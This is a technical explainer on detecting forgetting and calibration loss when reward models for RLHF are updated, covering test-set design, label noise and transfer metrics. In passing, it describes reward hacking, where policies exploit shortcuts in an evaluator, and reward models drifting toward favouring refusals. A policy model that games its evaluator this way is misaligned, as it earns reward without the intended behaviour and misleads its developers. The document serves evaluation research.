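# Measuring forgetting and calibration loss in continually updated reward models

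## How a reward model works and how an update can damage it

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and return a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators could not label that many responses, so the reward model scores them instead, and its errors pass into the policy.

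The reward model itself learns from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one an annotator preferred. Most developers connect scores to labels with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The margin is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

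Suppose A scores 2.0, B scores 0.5, and the annotator chose A. The margin is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% probability that the annotator prefers A. The penalty is small, about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen B, the penalty would be 1.70, and training would strongly push B's score up and A's score down.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the margin at 1.5 and the probability at 82%, so the data don't determine the zero point for each prompt. In practice, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a low average score was an unreliable sign of a hard prompt, because scores often reflected the length of a response or the number of turns in a conversation. Multiplying both scores by a positive number keeps A ahead of B but changes the stated confidence. Doubling them raises the margin to 3.0 and the probability to 95%, while halving them lowers the probability to 68%.

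Generative reward models, studied in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), do not produce such a score. They write a critique of the two responses and end with a verdict, so a developer who wants a probability has to obtain it some other way.

### Why developers update reward models

A reward model learns from responses that some earlier policy wrote. Training then moves the policy towards responses unlike any in that data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial features that correlate with quality come to dominate the score on these responses. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three resulting problems: the policy earns high reward without the intended behaviour, it produces kinds of response that the evaluator does not cover, or the scores bunch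 together until they carry little signal. *HPSv3++* (2026), a study of reward models for image generators, reports an example of bunching in which the standard deviation of an older reward model's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as training went on.

Starting with a better evaluator may not be an adequate substitute for updating it during training. Li and colleagues took the evaluator their system had reached by the end of training and used it, frozen, from the first step of a new run. The resulting policy scored 60.6 on a roleplay benchmark, compared with 65.7 when the evaluator had changed during training.

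*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, even with unlimited data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores depend on which policy wrote the compared responses, because each response is scored relative to the others in the comparisons. This dependence disappears only if a single score per response can reproduce every pairwise preference exactly, which may be impossible when many people's preferences are pooled. In one of the paper's constructed examples, with three responses and three types of annotator in nearly equal numbers, a slight change in the mix of annotators switches the reward-maximising policy from always giving the first response to always giving the second. New comparisons can therefore change the scores of old responses even if every label is sound.

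### Forgetting and calibration loss

Forgetting is a loss of correct judgements. It happens when an update changes the sign of the margin, so that the preferred response now gets the lower score instead of the higher one.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and how often those preferences occur, and calibration loss is a decline in that agreement. It can happen without any margin changing sign. If a reward model assigns 82% to its preferred response in each of 100 pairs, and annotators agree with it on 82 of them, the model is calibrated on those pairs. An update that doubles every margin raises the assigned probability to 95%, but annotators still agree on only 82 pairs, so the model has become overconfident without forgetting anything. A model can also forget and stay calibrated. If it drops to 60 correct out of 100 and its margins shrink to about 0.4,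 it has lost a good deal of knowledge but remains calibrated, since a margin of 0.4 corresponds to 60%.

Both failures are easy to miss. After an update, the obvious test is accuracy on held-out comparisons from the newest batch, which tends to rise because the update trained on similar material. The test doesn't include earlier kinds of judgement. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, as the doubling example shows.

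The policy's reward curve doesn't reveal the damage either, because it records the reward model's own scores. If an update stops the reward model from penalising invented citations, a policy that invents them will score higher and the curve will look normal. In some algorithms, a damaging update also corrupts the rewards for past behaviour. For example, PEBBLE, a 2021 method described in the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), relabels the policy's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, which saves fresh labelling.

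### Fine-tuning on new data alone

The update that takes the least compute is to continue training the existing reward model on only the new comparisons. It is also the riskiest for earlier judgements, because the training objective no longer includes them. Machine-learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model gets worse at earlier tasks after later fine-tuning.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) show in *FLoRA* how an update can damage a reward model. They trained one on 5,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to close a drawer. In robotics, the Bradley-Terry formula compares sums of rewards over short stretches of movement, here 50 steps long. They then fine-tuned the whole reward model for a hypothetical user who wants the drawer closed from the right, using 200 synthetic preferences for right-side over left-side closing, about 10% of them deliberately wrong.

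The fine-tuned model gave high reward only to a narrow region of positions and movements. A policy trained on it kept away from the left side, as the new user wished, but failed to close the drawer; it might push the table from the right instead. The 200 pairs compared one way of closing the drawer with another, so they gave little information about whether closing it was better than failing to. Marta and colleagues call this "catastrophic reward forgetting". Their remedy freezes the original weights and learns a small correction on top of them.

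The evidence from the simulated drawer task with 200 preferences is weaker than it looks in the picture. Policies trained on the fine-tuned reward model earned an average of 2,971 on the original task, and those trained with the frozen-weights method earned 3,576, but the reported uncertainties are around 900 and each method had only five runs. The result is clearer on a button-pressing task, where the fine-tuned version earned 210 and the frozen-weights version earned 1,044. The fine-tuned version also did worse on the new style in that task, plausibly because an arm that never reaches the button cannot press it in the preferred way.

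On real robots, fine-tuning the reward model did much worse than the frozen-weights method. After 200 preferences for closing a drawer slowly, a robot arm trained on the fine-tuned model pushed the drawer in by 0.05 cm on average, compared with 2.58 cm using the frozen-weights method. A four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person then received 100 preferences about which side to walk on. It reached its goal in 10% of trials with fine-tuning and 65% with the frozen-weights method.

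These experiments used small networks and very little new data, and their evidence is mostly the behaviour of policies, which shows only indirectly what a reward model has lost. They establish that the failure occurs, but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in a language-model evaluator with billions of parameters and many thousands of new comparisons.

### Keeping old comparisons in the update

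Replay mixes some earlier comparisons into training on the new ones. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which concerns language models in general, describes replay as a simple and effective mitigation. The robot experiments partly support this. Marta and colleagues included a baseline that reused the original comparisons alongside the new ones, and it beat plain fine-tuning on the original task in 11 of 12 settings, all except the drawer task with 200 preferences. In the drawer task, reusing the old data also reduced a measure of distance from the original reward function only slightly, from 0.327 to 0.311.

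Old data can also be used to constrain updates. At each training step, *HPSv3++* computes one update direction from new image comparisons and another from old ones. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the new update before applying it. After training, the standard deviation of scores rose from 2.79 to 5.63 on images from a newly covered generator, but only from 3.53 to 3.65 on images from an old one. The small change on old images is encouraging. On the new images, wider gaps between scores mean more confident probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the standard deviation alone cannot show whether annotators agree with the model that much more often.

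### Updating during the policy's own training

Much of the work from 2026 updates the evaluator while the policy is still learning. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) lists several existing schedules for evaluators that grade against written criteria: train policy and criteria jointly in one model, alternate between them at fixed intervals, or set them against each other at every step. Its own method decides when to switch based on how informative the rewards currently are. *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, updates the scoring part of its reward model five to ten times for each step of the generator. The gap between the average scores of generated and real videos grew during training with a fixed reward model but stayed near zero with the updated one. This is good evidence that the evaluator kept up with the generator, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator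 still ranks earlier videos correctly.

The source of the labels matters most for earlier judgements. Wang and colleagues use an evaluator to grade written critiques, and at every iteration they retrain it against a set of human critiques before using it to score other material. It stayed accurate throughout, while a frozen copy that began at a similar level deteriorated. They describe the frozen copy as probably "miscalibrated", but this happened because it was not updated, and updating it would fix the problem.

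Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a reward model without new human labels. They consider full retraining at each iteration too expensive, so they freeze most of the model and train only its scoring head and a small component that reads the policy's internal states. For each prompt, they label the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Win rates on a chat benchmark rose by 5.2% to 8.0% for policies trained this way. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model trained on its own rankings can reduce its training penalty by widening its margins, so its confidence can rise even if no person has agreed with those rankings. Freezing most of the weights limits how far old judgements can move, but it doesn't prevent this rise in confidence.

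The wider danger, according to the survey of reward hacking, is that the policy and evaluator settle on shared shortcuts when no outside human data constrains them. Li and colleagues add a different safeguard, the option to reject an update. Every five training steps, their system proposes revised evaluators, compares them with the current one on the same responses, and keeps the current one if no candidate is better. Without this option, the policy's roleplay score fell by 1.8 points. However, the comparison uses recent responses, so it could miss the loss of a judgement that mattered only earlier in training.

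### Cumulative retraining and CharacterFlywheel

Cumulative retraining trains each new version on all comparisons collected so far. Each update takes more compute than the last, but of the common approaches this one protects earlier judgements best, because every old pair still counts in the training objective. The protection is limited, because after ten equal batches the first makes up only a tenth of the data, and old and new labels conflict if the instructions to annotators have changed.

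The best-documented case is CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving the language models behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues report 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. In each round, the team deployed a model, gathered conversations, had annotators compare alternative responses, trained reward models on these comparisons, and used those reward models to train the next chat model. The team then tested the new model on live users, with disappointing results for one release, version 12. Because the aim was engagement, the preferences are mainly about which reply is more engaging, which is subjective, and annotators often disagree about it.

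Meta trained two kinds of preference model, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One scores each response separately with the Bradley-Terry formula, and its scores guide the policy's training. The other reads two responses together and predicts which is better; the team used it as a second measure in evaluation. The team trained each new version on every batch of comparisons up to its date, and kept the annotation guidelines as constant as the product allowed so that labels from different months stayed compatible. Nie and colleagues also tested four dated versions of the first kind of model on each of four dated batches, so one can check how successive updates affected earlier judgements.

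## Choosing and labelling the earlier comparisons to test on

To test whether a new version still makes earlier judgements correctly, a developer needs a legacy set of preference pairs, drawn from every earlier batch and never used to train any version. The developer has to set these pairs aside when each batch arrives. Otherwise cumulative retraining or replay will train on them, and a model can get a pair right simply because it was trained on that pair.

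Developers must also avoid using the pairs for smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or which candidate model to keep. If a developer trains five candidates and keeps the one with the best score on these pairs, that score is partly luck and will overstate how well the model does on fresh pairs.

### Splitting by prompt

One prompt often appears in several pairs. If some of them go into training, the rest are barely a new test, so all pairs that share a prompt should go either to training or to the legacy set. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 pairs from public preference datasets for a final test, then discarded 2,245 of them (about 9%) because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the study's data. Only 121 of the discarded pairs matched a training prompt. The others matched prompts in the validation or test data, which can still influence the choice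 of model.

That study compared prompts after normalising their text, which won't catch a reworded question. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers, can help with this. Nie and colleagues use them to thin out near-identical prompts in Meta's user traffic. A developer can also use them to group similar prompts before splitting the data, then put each whole group on one side of the split. The assignment has to be permanent, so that a prompt that returns in a later batch goes to the same side as its group.

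Sometimes the group kept together when splitting training and test data should be larger than a prompt. In Meta's interactive annotation, annotators compare two replies at every turn of a chat, so successive pairs share most of their text and the whole conversation should stay on one side of the split. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which predicts whether people like replies that draw on remembered personal details, splits its data by participant, because a model could otherwise learn a test participant's tastes during training.

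### Slices and quotas

The developer should label each legacy pair with its batch, its subject and the kind of judgement it tests, such as factual accuracy or following an exact instruction. The developer can then divide the set into slices and see which kind of judgement has got worse. For example, Meta's reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, and the team collected extra preference pairs to correct it. A later update could bring the bias back with little change in overall accuracy, but a slice of Hindi prompts would show it.

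Rare judgements need a quota because a random sample may include too few of them. Suppose that 1% of comparisons concern whether to refuse a dangerous request. A random legacy set of 2,000 pairs will contain about 20 of them. If an update reverses half of those, overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 points, which could easily be dismissed as noise, and 20 pairs are too few to measure accuracy on refusals separately. The developer should include refusal pairs at a much higher rate than they occur, and base the number on the smallest loss worth detecting. The quota should also include harmless requests that deserve an answer, or a reward model that has learned to score refusals higher everywhere will pass. This failure is realistic. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety data collected without precise instructions to annotators can make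 a model overly cautious.

Netflix built a test set this way for the language models that check its recommendation explanations, the short messages telling a viewer why a title might appeal. These checkers follow written criteria and are not reward models, but the sampling problem is the same. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 900 human-labelled explanations, of which about 54% were failures. Failures were far rarer in the system's output, so sampling alone would not have supplied enough. Experts wrote some of the failures by hand, and a language model generated other examples close to the pass mark. Accuracy on such a set isn't the same as accuracy on live traffic, so a developer who wants one overall figure has to weight each slice by its share of that traffic.

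### Including close calls

Accuracy on a pair changes only when its margin crosses zero, so a large margin can shrink a lot without affecting accuracy. Suppose an update adds a random amount to every margin, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair that started at 0.3 has a 27% chance of falling below zero, but one that started at 2.0 has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. Accuracy on a legacy set made of obvious pairs would therefore stay near 100% even after considerable early damage.

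The developer should therefore record each pair's margin under the version that first trained on its batch, and make sure that every slice contains enough pairs with small margins. If a slice's typical margin later falls from 2.0 to 0.8, the model is getting worse on that slice even if its accuracy hasn't changed. But a set made only of small-margin pairs would be a bad test too, because the model got some of them right by luck, and those will flip after any retraining.

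People are also less sure when two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

### How label errors hide a loss

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator routinely gives inconsistent answers to similar prompts, so dismissing a few careless annotators won't solve the problem of wrong labels. It's worth working out how much those labels distort a measured loss.

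Suppose the reward model picks the truly preferred response on a fraction a of pairs, and each recorded label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If an update changes a, the first e cancels out of the comparison, so measured accuracy changes by (1 − 2e) times the true change. With e = 20%, a true fall from 80% to 75% is measured as a fall from 68% to 65%. The developer needs more pairs to distinguish a three-point fall from chance than a five-point one. At e = 50%, the labels carry no information, so the test cannot detect any loss.

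Repeated judgements give an estimate of e. Two independent judgements agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants gave the same answer twice on 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which implies that e is about 20%. With so few comparisons, anything from 12% to 31% would be plausible, and people who remember their earlier answers will look more reliable than they are.

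Nie and colleagues at Meta tested more directly how noisy labels affect an evaluation. They had three annotators judge each pair in a set drawn from user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the conflicting ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous pairs. Some of the reward models were pointwise, meaning they score each response separately.

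| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| All labels | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random label per pair | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

The pointwise model's score barely changed from its untrained baseline on single labels, but it improved by about four points on unanimous pairs. A developer relying on single labels would conclude that training had taught the model almost nothing, and would also miss a loss of about four points.

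Random errors probably don't explain the whole difference. If every annotator erred at the same rate e on every pair, single labels would shrink a true gain by the factor d = 1 − 2e, and unanimous labels would shrink it by the factor d(3 + d²)/(1 + 3d²). The gain on single labels would then be at least a third of the gain on unanimous pairs for any e. In five of the six trained models, it was less than a third. Chance may account for some of this, but a likely reason is that people really differ about which reply is more engaging, so on contested pairs there was little for the model to learn about which reply a randomly chosen annotator would choose.

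The factor 1 − 2e also fails when errors follow a pattern. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noisy test labels are guaranteed to identify the best model only if errors are equally likely everywhere and in every direction. In one of its examples, with simple classifiers and heavily skewed errors, the model that looked best on noisy labels was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best available model. The equivalent for a reward model would be annotators who favour long answers. If an update taught the model to stop rewarding padding, the improvement would look like forgetting on a legacy set they had labelled.

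Three labels per pair are therefore worth paying for in the legacy set. They matter much less for training, at least for a subjective quality like engagement, since Meta's models did about as well on unanimous pairs when trained on one random label per pair. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too.

Other models can help find bad labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, had 114 models answer items from seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. GPT-5.4, used as a checker, confirmed that 98% of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong. When only seven models answered the items, that share fell to 71%. Strong models can share a mistake, and they are not authorities on what people find engaging,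 so people should use these flags to choose which pairs to recheck, not to change labels automatically.

### The cost of dropping contested pairs

A legacy set restricted to pairs on which annotators agreed unanimously gives a clear test of accuracy, but it leaves out contested judgements. An update could badly damage the reward model's handling of humour or political tone, where annotators often disagree, without changing the score.

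Keeping only unanimous pairs also distorts calibration. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A in each of a group of pairs. Three annotators will all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time, so A wins about 93% of the unanimous pairs. A reward model that correctly assigns 70% to A would look badly underconfident on them. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) argue that a model serving people with different values should distinguish preferences people share from those they dispute. A test set without contested pairs can't show whether a model does this.

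The solution is to store every vote. The developer can then measure accuracy on the unanimous pairs, measure calibration on individual votes from all pairs, and track the contested pairs separately.

### Separating forgetting from intended change

Some old labels are wrong because the developer has changed its mind. Version 12 of Meta's chat model used far too many emojis, so the team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for the next versions. If an old pair has an emoji-heavy reply as the winner, a later reward model that prefers the other reply may be doing what the team wanted. When Netflix's weekly reviews keep turning up a problem that the criteria don't cover, its experts rewrite the guidelines, and the team re-tunes the affected checkers to match.

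To tell the two apart, the developer should have annotators relabel a random sample from every slice in each round, using the current guidelines and without seeing the old labels. If a guideline revision clearly affects one kind of judgement, annotators should relabel every legacy pair of that kind. The choice of pairs must not depend on the new model's answers. If annotators re-examine only the pairs that the new model gets wrong, some labels will change by chance, and those changes can only favour the model, so its measured accuracy will rise even if it has not improved.

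A label can change through annotator error even when preferences haven't changed. With an error rate of 20%, two single labels for the same pair disagree 32% of the time under identical guidelines, and majority votes from two panels of three disagree 19% of the time. If both panels are unanimous, they contradict each other only about 3% of the time, so a unanimous reversal is good evidence of a real change. To estimate the effect of revised guidelines, the developer can also have some annotators relabel the pairs under the old ones. If these annotators reverse 15% of the labels and those using the new guidelines reverse 35%, the revision probably accounts for about 20 of those 35 percentage points.

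Accuracy should not fall on legacy pairs whose old labels annotators confirm. When annotators reverse a label, the developer replaces it, and accuracy against the new label should rise. The developer should remove pairs without a clear answer from the accuracy test but can keep them in the calibration test. The developer should also keep the original labels and their dates, and rescore the old reward model on the revised labels, since otherwise the comparison mixes a change in the model with a change in the test.

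Research on factual knowledge in language models uses a similar division. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) built separate tests for facts that an update should preserve and facts that it should replace. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tracked both through a series of updates. In all but one of the methods that changed the model's weights, scores on changed facts and stable facts moved in opposite directions, which a single average would have hidden. Preferences are harder to divide this way than facts, because a developer can't look up whether a preference has changed and has to ask people again.

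In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) show what can go wrong if a model retains everything. They used ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, and trained a small reward model on half of each person's data. They then reversed some people's ratings, so that a person's favourite response became the least favourite, and had the system choose among four responses. The score is the average rating of its choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

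A frozen reward model scored 0.604 when a quarter of the people had reversed their ratings, 0.541 when half had, and 0.480 when three quarters had. Choosing at random scored about 0.54 in all three cases. The frozen model had forgotten nothing, but it did worse than chance when three quarters of the people had reversed their ratings. On a legacy set with the old labels, it would have shown perfect retention.

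Forgetting everything at the same rate didn't work well either. PEARL becomes less certain only about the kinds of prediction that have turned out wrong. When half the people's preferences were reversed, it scored 0.641, while the best method that learned only from a sliding window of recent data scored 0.560. PEARL's lead over other methods was smaller, and one that restarted periodically trailed it by only two points. When nobody's preferences changed, selective forgetting lowered the score very little. PEARL scored 0.681, and a system that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating scored 0.684.

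The reward model in this experiment had only about 100,000 parameters, and the reversals were artificial. Each affected person's ratings reversed completely, while a new guideline would usually change only one kind of judgement. The results therefore provide little evidence about language-model evaluators, but they are good evidence that a model can get a perfect retention score on old labels even though it no longer serves the people it was built for.

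### Public benchmarks as outside tests

A public benchmark can supplement the legacy set with labels that stay the same when the developer's guidelines change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic (called Focus) and ties. In most domains, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that had not been released before. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the model prefers every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another, which ordinary preference pairs with a single winner don't test.

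Most of these labels concern correctness, so a lower score on them is hard to explain as an intended change in preferences. Safety labels are an exception, because developers differ about what a model should refuse.

Public benchmark items also leak into training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in its reward models' training data may have overlapped with the original RewardBench, and calls such contamination pervasive in preference data. Benchmark items in the newest training batch can hide forgetting, and removing them later may lower the score even though the model has forgotten nothing of value. Developers therefore need to check each batch against the benchmark's prompts before training on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which presents another public benchmark, suggests refreshing the items with new human preferences. This reduces leakage,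 but developers must then score the old reward models on the new items to keep the comparison fair.

The labels contain errors too. The share of RewardBench 2 labels that Land and Bikel flag as probably wrong ranges from 7% in safety to 21% in precise instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with suspect labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It also led the table that Malik and colleagues published, with 98.4% on the Focus domain. It therefore disagreed with the labels on only about eight of 495 prompts, but Land and Bikel suspect 42 of the Focus labels they analysed, so the model must agree with most of the labels they doubt. They consider contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark plausible, but couldn't check because the training data isn't public.

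High scores can also hide early damage, as large margins do in a legacy set. The leading model scores 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on safety, so most of those items are easy for it, whereas its 66.3% on precise instruction following leaves more items near the boundary. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as a benchmark becomes saturated and contaminated, its useful information shrinks to a small number of hard items that models haven't seen. A developer who keeps such a benchmark for years should track those items separately, because the average will increasingly reflect questions that every version gets right.

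## Accuracy on earlier batches and backward transfer

Once a legacy set contains test pairs from every batch, a developer can score each version of the reward model on all of them and put the results in an accuracy table, R. The entry R[i,j] is the accuracy of version i on test pairs from batch j. Version j is the first to train on batch j, so the diagonal entry R[j,j] is the model's accuracy on that batch just after first training on it. Entries below the diagonal show how that accuracy changed with later updates, and entries above it show the accuracy of earlier versions, which had not yet trained on the batch.

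Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed this table for image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. They summarise it with three numbers. For T versions and T batches:

average accuracy = mean of R[T,j] over all batches

backward transfer = mean of R[T,j] − R[j,j] over batches 1 to T−1

forward transfer = mean of R[j−1,j] − b[j] over batches 2 to T

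Here b[j] is the accuracy of a model with random weights on batch j, which should be about 0.5 for preference pairs. Backward transfer is negative if later training has, on average, made the model less accurate on earlier batches, and positive if it has made the model more accurate. The average excludes the newest batch because no later update could have reduced accuracy on it. Forward transfer measures how accurate each version is on the next batch before training on it.

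Backward transfer looks only at the start and end of each column. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, wanted a measure that also registers gains that a model makes and then loses. Their forgetting measure for batch j is the best accuracy of any earlier version minus the accuracy of the latest:

forgetting on batch j = max of R[i,j] over versions 1 to T−1, minus R[T,j]

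In one example, accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Backward transfer is −0.2 because it compares the final accuracy with the initial 0.7, while forgetting is 0.3 because it compares the final accuracy with the earlier peak of 0.8. A lower final accuracy reduces backward transfer but increases forgetting, which is negative when the latest version beats all the earlier ones.

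A method can avoid forgetting by hardly changing the model, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence. They train a reference model on all the data so far and define intransigence as its accuracy on the newest batch minus the updated model's. Under cumulative retraining from the same starting weights, the updated model is the reference model, so intransigence is zero by definition.

*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that a fall in accuracy can reflect confusion between similar classes rather than true forgetting. This is less of a concern for reward models, because a preference pair always has the same two possible labels, while an image classifier has more labels to confuse each time it learns new classes.

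### Different formulas under the same names

Later papers reuse these names for other quantities. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages R[i,j] − R[j,j] over every later version, not just the last. The review *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists both definitions. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses "backward transfer" for the plain average of the accuracies below the diagonal, so its image classifiers have values such as 76.5% and 91.7%, which don't show whether a model gained or lost accuracy. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code detection, defines forgetting as the size of backward transfer when that is negative. A model that loses five points on one task and gains five on another therefore has no forgetting under this definition.

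Definitions of forward transfer also vary. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues take the average accuracy above the diagonal without subtracting chance accuracy. All five methods in their experiment scored exactly 0.1, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares R[j,j] with the accuracy of a separate model trained on batch j alone. This comparison measures whether earlier learning helps a model learn the new batch, but it requires training one extra model per batch.

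### The accuracy table for Meta's reward models

CharacterFlywheel, by Nie and colleagues, includes a table with the accuracy of each of four reward models on each of four batches from late 2024. Each batch has test data from static and interactive chats. In static chats, annotators judged replies to an existing conversation, and in interactive chats, they talked to the character themselves and judged its replies as they went.

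| Model, by date of newest training data | Static: Sep | Static: Oct | Static: Nov | Static: Dec | Interactive: Sep | Interactive: Oct | Interactive: Nov | Interactive: Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
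| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

Backward transfer for each of the first three batches is the December model's accuracy on that batch minus the diagonal entry. On static chats, the differences are +0.017, +0.014 and +0.029, with a mean of +0.020. On interactive chats, they are +0.036, −0.013 and +0.020, with a mean of about +0.014.

The forgetting measure uses the best earlier score in each column as its reference. Forgetting on static chats is −0.010, +0.008 and −0.029, which average about −0.010. On interactive chats it is +0.001, +0.013 and −0.020, which average −0.002. By either measure, the December model was slightly better on old batches than its predecessors.

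The other definitions give very different numbers for the same models:

| Measure | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, latest version only | +0.020 | +0.014 |
| Backward transfer, averaged over every later version | +0.013 | +0.014 |
| "Backward transfer" as average accuracy below the diagonal | 0.737 | 0.638 |
| Forgetting, best earlier accuracy minus latest | −0.010 | −0.002 |
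| Forgetting, size of negative backward transfer | 0 | 0 |
| Forward transfer, accuracy on next batch minus 0.5 | +0.083 | +0.020 |
| "Forward transfer" as average accuracy above the diagonal | 0.573 | 0.516 |

The averages hide some losses. Accuracy on the October interactive batch fell from 0.644 to 0.624 in the November update and had recovered only to 0.631 by December. Accuracy on the September static batch dipped from 0.725 to 0.715 before rising to 0.742. Nie and colleagues also report accuracy on all data combined. For interactive chats, that figure rose from 0.627 to 0.632 in the November update, so a developer who watched only the combined figure would have missed the drop on the October batch. The published table doesn't give the number of test pairs in each batch, so readers can't tell whether drops of one or two points exceed chance.

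Nie and colleagues find that accuracy on earlier batches fell very little. They also report "limited backward transfer", meaning that new data did not improve the model much on old batches, and suggest that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. They credit the stability to their near-constant annotation guidelines.

The entries above the diagonal are less reassuring. The September model scored 0.572 on October's static chats and 0.503 on its interactive chats, so it was barely better than chance on live conversations from the following month. Even the +0.083 for static chats may overstate what earlier preference data contributed, because 0.5 may be too low a baseline for a reward model built on a capable language model. In Meta's separate experiment on label noise, a pointwise model with no preference training scored 59% on pairs from user traffic.

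Lin and colleagues think accuracy on the next batch is the figure that matters, because a deployed model always faces data from after its training. They recommend testing each model on the next batch and then adding that whole batch to the training data. This uses every label twice, but they acknowledge that it leaves no held-out data for measuring what the model has forgotten.

Each of Meta's four models trained on every batch up to its date, so the results don't show that training on new data alone is safe. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two approaches on small images from 100 classes, which arrived ten classes at a time. Retraining on everything gave an average backward transfer of +0.07, and fine-tuning on the newest classes alone gave −0.33. The gap would probably be smaller for a reward model, because preference batches overlap far more than separate image classes do, but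 Meta didn't train the fine-tuned version needed to measure it.

### Gradient projection in HPSv3++

The June 2026 study *HPSv3++* reports accuracy before and after an update that used old comparisons only as a constraint. The update started from HPSv3, an image reward model trained on 285,000 comparisons, and made one pass over 191,466 comparisons of images from a newer generator. Annotators had judged these images separately for aesthetic quality and for how closely they followed the prompt.

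The projection, which removes whatever part of a new update conflicts with the old comparisons, works on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the training loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradient from a few new comparisons, g_new, has a positive inner product with the gradient from a few old ones, g_ref, a step that reduces the loss on the new data also reduces it on the old, and the method applies g_new unchanged. Otherwise it uses this instead:

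g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / |g_ref|²) g_ref

In a model with two weights, if g_ref = (0, 2) and g_new = (3, −1), the inner product is −2 and |g_ref|² is 4, so g_proj = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The projection keeps the change to the first weight and removes the change to the second, which would have raised the old loss.

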